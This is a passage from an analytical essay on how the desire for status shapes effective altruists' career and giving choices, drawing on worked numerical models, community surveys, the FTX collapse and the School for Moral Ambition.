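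Some members doubt that the gap between status and impact is large. One commenter on freedomandutility's post observed that people who write influential books, appear on podcasts or shape policy tend to have high status in the movement. But those are the people other members hear about. Someone who quietly improves how a health ministry orders vaccines would not come to mind as a counterexample, however many lives she saved. Even if status tracks impact fairly well overall, it may still favour the lower-impact of two jobs open to a particular person.

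People also tend to admire results, which puts anyone who takes a worthwhile risk at a disadvantage. Suppose one project will certainly do 20 units of good and another has a 5% chance of doing 1,000. The risky project does 50 units on average, but 19 out of 20 people who choose it will achieve nothing. Someone who wants respect would probably do better to choose the safe project.

### A choice between two jobs

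Suppose a woman with a talent for logistics has two offers. She could manage supplies for a government vaccination programme, which would do 10 units of good a year and give her a standing of 2 among effective altruists. Or she could do research at an organisation they admire, which would do 6 units of good and give her a standing of 8. If she gives standing a weight of *w* and impact the rest, each job is worth this much to her:

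(1 − w) × impact + w × standing.

| Weight on standing | Vaccination job | Research job | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Vaccination |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 6.4 | Vaccination |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | Either |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 7.2 | Research |

She takes the research job if the weight is above 40%. This figure depends on the units chosen, so it is useful only for comparing one decision with another. If the vaccination job did 7 units of good instead of 10, a weight above 14% would be enough. A slight concern for standing can therefore change a close decision, where it does little harm, but only a strong concern would make her knowingly give up 4 units of good a year.

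She may also give them up without knowing it. Suppose she asks three people how much good each job would do. Their estimates are 6, 10 and 14 for the vaccination job and 1, 6 and 11 for the research job, so the averages are 10 and 6. She wants the research job to score higher, so she looks harder for flaws in the answers that count against it. She dismisses the 14 as naive and the 1 as ignorant. The averages are now 8 and 8.5, and she chooses research because it seems to do more good.

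She is sincere when she says that she chose for impact. She gave status no weight in the final comparison, but her desire for it affected which estimates she questioned. She could guard against this by deciding whose judgement to trust before hearing their views.

She might also want standing for altruistic reasons. If each unit of standing enabled her to do an extra half unit of good, through contacts and grants, the vaccination job would do 11 units of good in total and the research job 10. If each enabled her to do more than two thirds of a unit, the research job would do more good. But some of these gains come at other people's expense. If her reputation wins her a grant that would otherwise have gone to an equally good project, the grant does no more good overall.

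### What members say about themselves

A pseudonymous newcomer to the EA Forum described wanting to dye their hair like a well-known AI safety researcher's. They liked the researcher's hair because they associated it with someone they admired, even though it was no guide to what would suit them. They worried that their interest in AI safety research came partly from the same admiration. If thoughtful people believe the work is important, that is some evidence that it is, but the newcomer found it hard to separate this evidence from a simple wish to do what those people did.

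The newcomer also suspected themselves of seeking approval, since doing AI safety research might make many admired people like them more. Unlike mere copying, such as the copying by shoppers in Cross and colleagues' simulation, seeking approval requires an audience. The newcomer had hidden the forum's vote totals on their screen to make approval less tempting.

Another member, who was retraining to do AI safety research, admitted to wanting "honour and glory, status, and prestige" and asked whether such people were unwelcome. They had given a tenth of their income, at first believing that the community would not accept them otherwise. They argued that their motive made no practical difference because they wanted glory for improving the world. A commenter asked, in effect, whether they would tell a funder to support someone else's better project instead of their own. The member conceded that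 they would be reluctant to. Most people would be, as another participant pointed out, and wanting a salary is enough to explain that reluctance.

Confessions like these show that the motive exists, but not how common it is. If twenty people in a movement of ten thousand confess, only those twenty may have the motive, or everyone may have it and few notice it or care to say so. People who confess may also be unusual. In a community that admires frankness about one's own biases, admitting to status-seeking can win respect, though less for someone using a pseudonym. And if people are as bad at seeing their own motives as Hanson thinks, those who confess may be wrong about theirs too.

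### What surveys add

Surveys reach more people, but they have mostly asked about other things. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of the movement's leaders which skills and hires would be most valuable. Their answers can show what employers want, but not why people apply for the jobs.

*Updates on community health survey results*, by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, covers 398 members who answered questions between December 2023 and January 2024. Of the 304 who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community, 22% called its choice of causes a very important reason and 20% called its leadership one. The report puts complaints about groupthink and "unwarranted deference" in a category about the community's reasoning, and complaints about favouring certain schools in one about elitism. Neither category was among the five most often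 called very important.

This is only weak evidence against Vaughan, since people who have adapted to what a group admires have little reason to complain about it. Moss also said in the comments that much of the community had historically been extremely deferential to its main organisations. In a 2024 survey, members who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community. This may be because they get more respect, but people also tend to enjoy groups that agree with them.

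Researchers could test the claim about careers directly by asking members how much respect each of fifty jobs would bring, asking outside specialists how much good each would do, and counting the qualified applicants for each. If respected jobs attract more qualified applicants than less respected jobs that are equally useful and well paid, standing is probably influencing careers. The specialists should come from outside the movement because members may overrate the impact of jobs they admire, as the woman with two offers did.

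### A youth movement

Hanson thinks that effective altruists' ambitions owe a good deal to their youth. In *Youth Movements*, which he wrote after speaking at EA Global, he imagines an "effective cars" movement. Its activists have discovered that cars should get people to work reliably instead of serving as plant pots, but they can't design, repair or drive one. Hardly anyone opposes using evidence to do good, so Hanson looked for something more distinctive in effective altruism. He concluded that it was the usual belief of young groups throughout history that older people have run things badly and a new generation deserves to take over.

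Hanson's evidence was that the people with influence in the movement were strikingly young. They preferred founding new organisations to improving old ones, and most seemed to know little about the details of any particular charitable area. They praised intelligence, flexibility and idealism, which are strengths of the young, more than experience. They also worried that their older selves might go back on their commitments. This was not entirely a criticism, since he thought such movements could bind a generation into a coalition that later gains skill, learns to compromise and has real influence.

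Hanson also thought that effective altruists exaggerated how much good ideas differ from bad ones. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had told the conference that some ways of helping are vastly better than others. Hanson contrasted this with data from another speaker, Eva Vivalt, in which the estimated effects of different programmes looked close to a bell curve. He later accepted the correction that Vivalt had compared different ways of achieving the same goal, so her data did not show how much the goals a donor might choose differ in value.

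A more ordinary explanation for the members' youth is that effective altruism began at a university and asks people to reconsider their careers, which is easier at 22 than at 50. Young people would be common in the movement even if none of them wanted to replace anyone. Hanson's account can still be checked as members grow older, which they are now doing. If they favour new organisations because older people hold the good positions in existing ones, they should lose this preference once they hold good positions themselves, and recruits who join at 50 should never have had it.

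### Joining early as a bet

People who join a young movement may gain prestige later if it succeeds. A member who had just read Simler and Hanson's book suggested that effective altruists were getting "in at the ground floor". If their ideas became common sense, they would get credit for having been right all along, and the fields they had built their careers in would become more prestigious. Someone objected that an ambitious graduate could impress more people by taking up social justice. The member answered that social justice offered immediate rewards, while those of effective altruism would come later.

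If this is right, members should lose motivation when the movement seems to have stopped growing. How much they lose should depend on where their standing comes from. Suppose a member values the respect of her friends in the movement at 15 points, and the prestige she would gain if the movement succeeded at 100. If she thinks it has a 10% chance of success, she can expect 25 points in total. If the chance falls to 5%, she can expect 20, which is a fifth less. A member with no friends in the movement would lose half, because he can expect only the prestige.

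Another member thought that hidden motives would make people undervalue growth, because newcomers compete with existing members for status and may be less enjoyable company. On this view, status-seekers at the centre of the movement might be relieved when growth stalls, while those at its edges would be discouraged. Testing the status explanation therefore requires predicting in advance which members will be discouraged.

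Growth stalled after FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to CEA, engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. Members' average satisfaction with the community fell from 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 to 6.95 among those who answered the *EA Survey 2022* after the collapse. Moss and colleagues found that it was 6.77 a year later, when 39% of members said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% said more engaged.

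CEA's programmes grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, above its target of 7.5 to 10%. That year's London conference drew 1,596 people, more than any previous EA Global, according to *A reflection on EA Global London 2025*.

At first sight this supports the idea of a bet, since members became less engaged while growth was weak. But the scandal could have caused both changes. Members who felt betrayed or ashamed had reason to withdraw whatever they thought of the movement's prospects. CEA also writes in *Stewardship* that it "explicitly deprioritized" growth in 2024, so weak growth that year was partly its own choice. And average satisfaction was already back to 7.11 in the 2024 survey, before growth resumed. (That survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the one in 2022, by one reader's estimate, and the people who didn't answer may have been less satisfied.)

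The specific things members gave up are more informative. In Moss and colleagues' survey, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects. Only 4.3% had stopped working on all its projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating. People who belonged mainly for prestige should have been more likely to drop the work along with the name, though people who had dropped everything were unlikely to answer the survey. Giving up the name does not prove vanity either, since a discredited name can harm a good project.

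### Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation

Before FTX collapsed, few effective altruists had higher standing than its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. *How could we have avoided this* notes that his fortune made up a very high proportion of the movement's total wealth. Outsiders admired him too. The New Republic wrote that people had thought him "the reasonable voice of a Wild West industry" and believed he had a moral compass. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to* mentions the sentence in arguing that the crucial issue was fraud, rather than risky bets or bad management.

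Shortly after FTX collapsed, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in a direct message whether the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. According to Futurism, he replied "Yeah", adding that this wasn't all of it but was a lot. In further messages quoted in Fox News' *Progressive FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried admits ethical image an act*, he said that he had to be good at talking about ethics because that is partly what reputations are made of. He also said he felt bad for people who got hurt by "this dumb game we woke westerners play", in which everyone says the right things to be liked.

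This sounds like a confession that supports the signalling explanation, but Bankman-Fried had deceived people, so his word is weak evidence even when it counts against him. *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* says that he seemed to have lied in earlier interviews for publicity, and that much of this one looked similar. The writer Molly White warned in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that his only aim by then was to stay out of prison. That aim doesn't explain these messages well, since calling his ethics a front would hardly help him in court. It better explains why he backed away from many of them in a later interview.

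His words are also ambiguous. He may have meant that he never cared about doing good, or that he did care but thought other people's rules about honest business were only for show. In the second case, his altruism was real but did not protect his customers.

In a comment on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), a former employee of Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, described how Bankman-Fried's reputation worked. He came across as a quirky billionaire when he played a computer game while talking to famous investors, but just seemed rude when he did it to an employee. The investors apparently took his inattention as a countersignal, a sign that he was too successful to need good manners. That inference depended on other evidence of his success, above all his fortune, which somebody needed to check.

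### Was condemning fraud an empty display?

On 10 November 2022 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published a post calling on everyone with a public platform to make clear that they did not support fraud in the service of effective altruism. He argued that people easily persuade themselves that taking money or power is for everyone's benefit, and that others can cooperate more safely with someone who has ruled out fraud in advance. The post has 712 points on the EA Forum, but some readers strongly downvoted it on LessWrong, where it appeared as *We must be very clear*.

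One of them objected that being ethical is different from signalling it, and that Hubinger was asking only for signals. Others feared groupthink, or saw no reason for a website about reasoning to take responsibility for another movement's donor. On the EA Forum, someone pointed out that anyone planning a fraud would make the same promise.

Defenders replied that groups need to coordinate against dishonest people, and that outsiders rightly distrust a group that can't. A condemnation can help a group coordinate even if it reveals little about the speaker. When many members condemn fraud in public, each learns that the others would object to it, and anyone who suspects a colleague of fraud can expect support.

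A member's condemnation of fraud is weak evidence of that member's views. Suppose 10 members in 100 would excuse fraud for a good cause. Six of them condemn it anyway, and four are too honest or too stubborn to do so. Of the other 90, suppose 80 condemn it and 10 refuse because they dislike collective statements. Then 7% of the 86 who condemn fraud would excuse it, compared with 10% of all members and 29% of the 14 who stay silent. An observer learns more from silence than from condemnation, but most of the silent members still oppose fraud, and it would be unfair to treat them as suspects.

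Critics also complained that the condemnations were vague. One found it strange that people who had debated whether to lie to Nazi officials now claimed to condemn all fraud unequivocally. Hubinger answered that people say murder is wrong without listing the exceptions. That is a fair defence of ordinary moral talk, but a more specific promise would have been more useful because others could check whether the speaker kept it. One commenter asked whether members would refuse Bankman-Fried's money if he made a few billion dollars some other way, and wrote that refusing it would be the "real costly signal of commitment".

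Returning money is stronger evidence of concern for the victims of a fraud than condemning it, because an organisation that cared nothing about them would find it harder to justify. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, said it would set aside a $1.25 million grant from FTX's foundation and return it to the exchange's customers or creditors. The group acknowledged that its decision was fairly easy because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters, and that organisations that had already spent theirs faced a harder choice.

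### Status, money, trust and oversight

Admiration for Bankman-Fried may help explain why effective altruists didn't question him more. *I'm less approving of the EA community now* complains that some members knew his public image was partly manufactured and didn't speak up. But trust can have the same effect without anyone seeking status. MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and hated himself for "falling for this deception". People who believe a friend shares their values may see no need to check what he tells them.

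Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has written that critics often give up when people keep asking them to investigate further before publishing. This intimidated him into not sharing his concerns about FTX more widely, which he considers "one of the worst mistakes of my career".

Fear of losing money could have silenced even people who did not admire Bankman-Fried. Suppose a woman whose project depends on his grants begins to suspect fraud. If she speaks up and is wrong, she loses funding worth £100,000 to her. If she is right, she gains credit worth £40,000 to her. Unless she also gives weight to his customers' losses, she will speak up only if she is more than 71% sure.

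Silence of this kind can hide what people know collectively. Suppose the initial chance of a serious fraud is 5%, and four members have each noticed something different that is three times as likely if there is a fraud as if there isn't. Each puts the chance at 14% and says nothing. If they shared what they had noticed, they would put it at 81%. The higher figure assumes that their clues are independent. If all four had heard the same story from one former employee, they would have only one clue and should still say 14%. A commenter on *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* doubts that rumours are much use for detecting fraud, because clear evidence of fraud would not have remained a rumour.

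Professional investors also failed to catch the fraud at FTX. Sequoia, SoftBank and BlackRock all invested in the company, and they did not need effective altruists' approval. Sam Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement is therefore unlikely to explain their mistake, though his wider reputation may have impressed them. Weak oversight is a simpler explanation. An auditor with full access to the accounts could have asked where the customers' deposits were, whether or not the auditor admired him.

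Status might still explain why people close to Bankman-Fried did not press for better oversight, but its influence is hard to separate from that of money, since many of his admirers also hoped for his grants. One test could compare members who had heard the same warnings about him, some of whom depended on his money while others admired him but had no prospect of receiving any. If only those who depended on his money kept quiet, money is the more likely reason.

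## Redirecting the desire for status

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Hanson advised effective altruists to start by assuming that they are much like everybody else, and to be most suspicious of reasons for thinking themselves better. A community that takes this advice has to assume that its members put some of their effort into winning respect. If it asked them to care less about respect, those who want it badly would have good reason to pretend to comply, because people tend to withhold status from those who seem to want it. Most proposals instead try to change what people must do to earn respect.

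| Response | How it should work | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Change what observers admire | Donors choose effective charities because their friends expect it | Donors seem self-righteous |
| Make good qualities visible | Members stop working on indirect signals | Members work on the published measure instead |
| Praise neglected work | Useful jobs gain standing | The praise comes too late or lasts too long |
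| Recruit ambitious people openly | Outsiders compete for useful jobs | The prestige depends on turning most of them away |

### Telling everyone, not just donors

Hanson thinks telling everybody which charities are effective matters more than telling each donor. He compares this with Rolex, which advertises to huge audiences although hardly anyone in them will ever buy one of its watches. Buyers want other people to see the watch and think them special, so those people must know what a Rolex is. Advertisers also pay more per viewer for very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl's, because each viewer knows that many others have seen the same advert. This is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

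Take again the friend who gains 1 by praising an effective gift if another friend agrees with her and loses 2 if not. Suppose the other friend will agree only if he has seen the evidence. A charity evaluator posts the evidence to 80% of the households in a town, but nobody knows how many others received it. If she guesses that 30% did, she can expect

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1

from praising the gift, so she says nothing. In a second town the evaluator reaches the same 80% with a television advert, and everyone knows how many people watched it. She can now expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she praises the gift. People in the two towns know equally much about charities, but only in the second can a donor win admiration by acting on it.

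Real towns may not behave like this. Effective altruists admire effective giving, but they chose to join a group that admires it. Nemirow's participants thought less of a donor who had ignored a better charity, which is encouraging, but they were judging strangers in a story. An evaluator could test Hanson's advice by mailing evidence to households in some towns, advertising to an equal share of people in others, and comparing how much the two groups of towns gave to the recommended charities.

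Hanson bases his warning that such campaigners may seem holier than thou on public goods games. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar she puts in, so she does best by keeping her money, though all four would double theirs if everyone put in everything. When players can punish one another, they punish those who give little, which encourages giving. But they also punish some who give more than average. Hanson thinks they resent the implied claim to be better, and Wiblin, his interviewer, compared this to resenting a colleague who works too hard.

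This resentment is far from universal. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that players in Boston and Melbourne rarely punished generous givers, while players in Athens and Muscat often did. Some of the punishment may also have been revenge, since people who give a lot are the most likely to have punished others in earlier rounds.

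Hanson suspects that resentment also motivates much criticism of effective altruism, because the reasons critics give "kind of don't make sense". Wiblin replied that he was enjoying cynical explanations of other people's behaviour rather than his own. But a bad argument is poor evidence of a hidden motive, because people make bad arguments for many reasons.

The comparison with watches shows a difficulty, though. A man who doesn't own a Rolex has done nothing wrong, and the adverts don't suggest that he has, but he may well feel accused if he hears that his favourite charity does a hundredth as much good as another. Campaigners can soften the accusation by comparing charities without mentioning donors, but they can't remove it entirely if they want his friends to expect better of him.

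### Publishing the quality itself

People buy expensive things to show that they are rich when they could publish their bank statements, and use long words to show that they are clever when they could publish test scores. Hanson thinks they waste a great deal of effort this way because they don't like to admit that they are signalling. He has proposed that governments make direct signals easier or even compulsory. Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland have each at some time let the public see parts of individual tax records. Hanson would consider adding health tests and yearly tests of intelligence or knowledge. Anyone could look up the results, perhaps through glasses that recognise faces.

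Spence's job-market model shows how much workers could gain from a more direct signal. When employers required an education level of 1.5, the more productive workers earned 2 and kept 1.25 after the cost of education. Suppose a compulsory test reveals productivity perfectly and costs each worker 0.05. The more productive workers now keep 1.95 and the less productive 0.95. If half the workers are of each kind, the average worker keeps 1.45, compared with 1.125 under the education requirement. But if nobody had been signalling before, everyone would have earned 1.5, and the test would leave the less productive workers with over a third less. People who expect to score badly therefore have a good reason to oppose direct signals, even if they think indirect ones are wasteful.

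Making a test compulsory also means that nobody has to ask for it and seem to be making an accusation. Hanson gives the example of paternity tests. A new father may not dare to ask for one because asking would insult the mother, but he would not need to ask if every newborn were tested. Similarly, an effective altruist who asked to see FTX's accounts in 2021 would have seemed to accuse Sam Bankman-Fried of wrongdoing. If charities had required an independent audit from every donor above a certain size, nobody would have had to risk looking disloyal. This is probably the most useful form of Hanson's idea for a small community, since it reveals something that matters without ranking the members.

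A reader of Hanson's blog objected that ranking a group's members could do harm, because groups keep rank vague on purpose. On this account, which the reader gave from memory, a group is most stable when everyone knows who is at the top and bottom, while the rest can treat one another as equals. If members could see exactly where they stood, those in the middle would have more reason to compete over small differences and sabotage each other.

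Anderson and Hildreth's experiment gives some support to this worry, because students who ranked below their group were less happy than those of equal rank, while those who ranked above it were no happier. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Norway, where tax records became easy to search online in 2001. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found in a 2020 paper that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%. People may have spent less on showing off their wealth, but the change seems to have made poorer people less happy.

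Any published measure also gives people a reason to raise their scores without doing better work. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons responded by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. Similarly, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time on difficult questions could raise her published accuracy to 95% by answering only questions whose answers are nearly certain. Letting somebody else choose the questions would prevent this. A measure of how much good a person does would be much harder to fix, because nobody has an accurate one, and publishing a rough one would encourage members to exploit its errors.

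### Praise for neglected work

A community can also try to raise the standing of useful jobs that few people admire. In 2017 CEA made "Doing Good Together" a theme of its EA Global conferences. In his San Francisco keynote, *Doing good together*, MacAskill (2017) encouraged effective altruists to think of themselves as a coordinated community rather than as individuals doing good alone. Kerry Vaughan later explained that the theme was meant to get people to consider what they were comparatively best at, so that the movement would not become a thousand bad AI safety researchers. CEA also held a retreat for people interested in operations (the finance, hiring, events and administration that keep an organisation running) and worked with 80,000 Hours to persuade more people to do such work.

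The example of the woman with two job offers shows why praise might help. She chose research over the vaccination job if she gave standing a weight above 40%. If conference speakers raised the standing of the vaccination job from 2 to 5, she would choose research only if the weight was above 57%. Anyone with a weight between those figures would switch to the vaccination job. But the speakers would achieve nothing by raising the standing of both jobs equally, because her choice depends on the difference in standing between them.

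There is little evidence about what the conferences achieved. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, November 2017* (2017), its chief executive called shaping norms "challenging" and asked readers whether they had noticed any change of focus. The effects of the campaign for operations are better documented. 80,000 Hours reported in 2020 that more members had become interested in the work, partly because of its own article, and that openings had become more competitive. It also said that organisations were finding it easier to hire people from outside the community. Those people can't have come for the respect of effective altruists, so praise did not cause all of the improvement.

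The improvement may not have lasted. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* observed that members talked less about such careers than they had a couple of years earlier. By early 2022 several people who hired for effective altruist organisations were again describing a serious shortage, especially of experienced managers. One recruiter, whose organisations let staff work from anywhere and got more than a hundred applications for each post, said there had never been a shortage. The recruiter thought the organisations that struggled were offering modest pay in San Francisco or London. If so, higher salaries or remote work would have done more than a speech to fill those posts.

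Even if praise draws people into fields that are short of workers, changing careers takes months or years, so the praise may still be attracting applicants after every post is filled. Money is easier to adjust, and some members have therefore suggested grants for people whose work gets less notice than it deserves. They have also suggested giving more credit for sensible risks, whether or not they succeed. But someone would have to decide who deserved these rewards, and members would then have reason to impress that person.

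Members can also seek approval outside their main job. One effective altruist suggested meeting that need in other parts of life, or spending some time on things that win admiration, such as forum posts, so as to choose a main job on its merits. But the desire for respect, unlike hunger, probably does not go away once it is satisfied. In Willer's experiment, people who heard that their group thought them highly honourable worked harder for the group.

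A choir or a football team could still help, because a member who has friends there loses a smaller share of the respect she has by disagreeing with effective altruists. Suppose she values her standing among effective altruists at 10 and would lose half of it by criticising an admired donor. That is half of all the respect she has if they are her only friends, but only a quarter if she also values her standing in the choir at 10. The difference may be enough to make her speak, though her friends in the choir will have their own opinions about how she should spend her money.

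### The School for Moral Ambition

In 2024, billboards in the Dutch financial district read, "If you're so talented, why do you work here?" (Ainsworth 2024, *How do we get talented people out of a 'bullshit job'*). They advertised the School for Moral Ambition, a nonprofit that the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman founded with four others to redefine success. Bregman compares effective altruists to the Quakers, who he says were very weird but right about some fundamental issues (EA Forum, *School for Moral Ambition*). He wants his own movement to be broader and more ordinary, like the Evangelicals.

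The School for Moral Ambition recruits people who want to be exceptional and offers them a different way to achieve that. Its *Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained* describes a seven-month programme for professionals on full salary. After a month's training, they join organisations that work on tobacco control or on changing how people produce food, many of them in Brussels. A separate programme pays Harvard students $15,000 to spend a summer on problems such as climate change or AI safety. The School's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the School recruits these students on the same timetable as banks and management consultants, who otherwise reach them first.

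The School for Moral Ambition's *Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here's Our Impact So Far* (2025) reports 1,403 applications for its professional fellowships in two years and 121 for the first 12 places at Harvard. Bregman (2026) writes in *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video* that the 121 applicants were 8% of all third-year students at Harvard. The School is now starting fellowships at Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford, with 12 places at each.

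Of the 22 professionals in the first group, 16 (73%) still work in their new fields. One became director of a European tobacco-control organisation, and two others founded their own organisation. These results are promising, but there is no comparison group, and people who apply are already thinking of leaving their jobs. If 10 of 22 equally good applicants who were turned down had changed fields anyway, the fellowship would account for about six of the 16 career changes. The School could measure its effect by choosing at random among its last few dozen candidates and comparing those it accepted with those it turned down.

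It would still be unclear whether status was the cause, because fellows also get a salary, training and introductions. The figures also don't show how much good the fellows do in their new jobs. The School has reported that pressure to "go all in" overwhelmed some people who were still exploring, and it now offers them smaller steps. Some effective altruists like the School's energy but worry that it measures results less strictly than they do and that "moral ambition" is becoming a catchphrase.

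An experiment in Zambia offers better evidence on whether appealing to ambition attracts the wrong people. When the government was hiring community health workers, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues had the adverts stress career prospects in some districts and helping the community in others. They reported in 2020 that the career adverts attracted applicants who cared less about others on average. But the most talented of these applicants, who got the jobs, cared just as much as those who answered the community adverts. They also did their work better than the health workers recruited through the community adverts, and child malnutrition was 25% lower in their areas.

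That result strongly supports Bregman's approach, but it depended on employers having many applicants to choose from, as the School does, and on work whose results people could see. Ambitious recruits might do much worse in a field where nobody can tell good work from bad, since they could get ahead just by looking successful.

The supply of this kind of prestige is also limited. A place at the School impresses people partly because the School rejects nine in ten Harvard applicants. If it admitted everyone, a fellowship would not distinguish one student from another, just as education does not distinguish workers in Spence's model when they all have the same amount. The School can expand to other universities as long as it stays selective at each, but most of the people it inspires will not get the prestige of a fellowship.

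### Would talking about status make it worse?

Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that humans have too many flaws to be trusted yet with building powerful AI. One flaw he lists is that people care greatly about status and power, but almost nobody reasons about this openly when discussing how to do good. He asks why no version of effective altruism discusses how to use people's status motives to do more good. He suggests that such talk might strengthen those motives and make people less altruistic, at least for a while, but he dislikes the alternative of carrying on "while blindfolding ourselves to this aspect of human nature".

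Wei Dai overstates the silence about status. Vaughan, freedomandutility and the newcomer who wanted to dye their hair all discussed it in public, as did the people who answered them. But they mostly described the problem, and nobody has produced the plan Wei Dai wants, including ways to prevent harm when what people admire differs from what is useful. When a reader mentioned Bregman's School, Wei Dai replied that he meant analysing the lever, "not just going ahead and pulling" it.

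Another reader compared the status game to Chesterton's fence, something people should not remove until they know why it was put there. This reader argued that status and power may be what get most people to do anything at all, and that a society that gave its highest honours to reflection might get little done. This is a good reason not to try to abolish the desire for status, but people can still discuss how to use it, and they would need some discussion to learn what purpose the status game serves.

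Wei Dai fears a form of what psychologists call crowding out, in which an outside reward weakens a motive that people already had. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments on this effect. People who expected money or prizes for an interesting task were less likely to continue it voluntarily afterwards. Praise generally had the opposite effect, unless it seemed intended to control them. This evidence suggests that thanking a donor is fairly safe, but promising her admiration if she gives more could backfire.

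The experiments with audiences had mixed results. Rewards failed to motivate the Princeton students in public but did motivate the high-school students. All these experiments also changed the rewards people received, whereas Wei Dai is asking whether people become less generous after discussing the fact that generosity wins respect.

Suppose half the members of a group are committed to helping others. In a given year, 80% of the committed members donate, and so do 20% of the rest. So half the group gives, and an observer can be 80% confident that a donor is committed. The group then talks frankly about how much people admire donors, and giving among the uncommitted rises to 60%. Charities gain because 70% of the group now gives, but donating is a weaker signal, since an observer can be only 57% confident that a donor is committed.

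The committed members might dislike being taken for status-seekers, or start to think of their own giving as a performance. But if everyone gives the same amount, their rate of giving would have to fall from 80% to below 40% before charities received less because of the conversation. A smaller fall could still matter in a group that relies on committed people for work that no one can check.

Effective altruists could measure this in their local groups. Half the groups, chosen at random, would spend an evening discussing how to use the desire for status, while the rest discussed something else. Some weeks later, every member would receive $50 to keep or give away, and no one could find out which they did. If members who had discussed status gave away less, Wei Dai would have reason to worry. If they gave as much as the others in secret and more in public, keeping people unaware of their desire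 for status would be doing no good.
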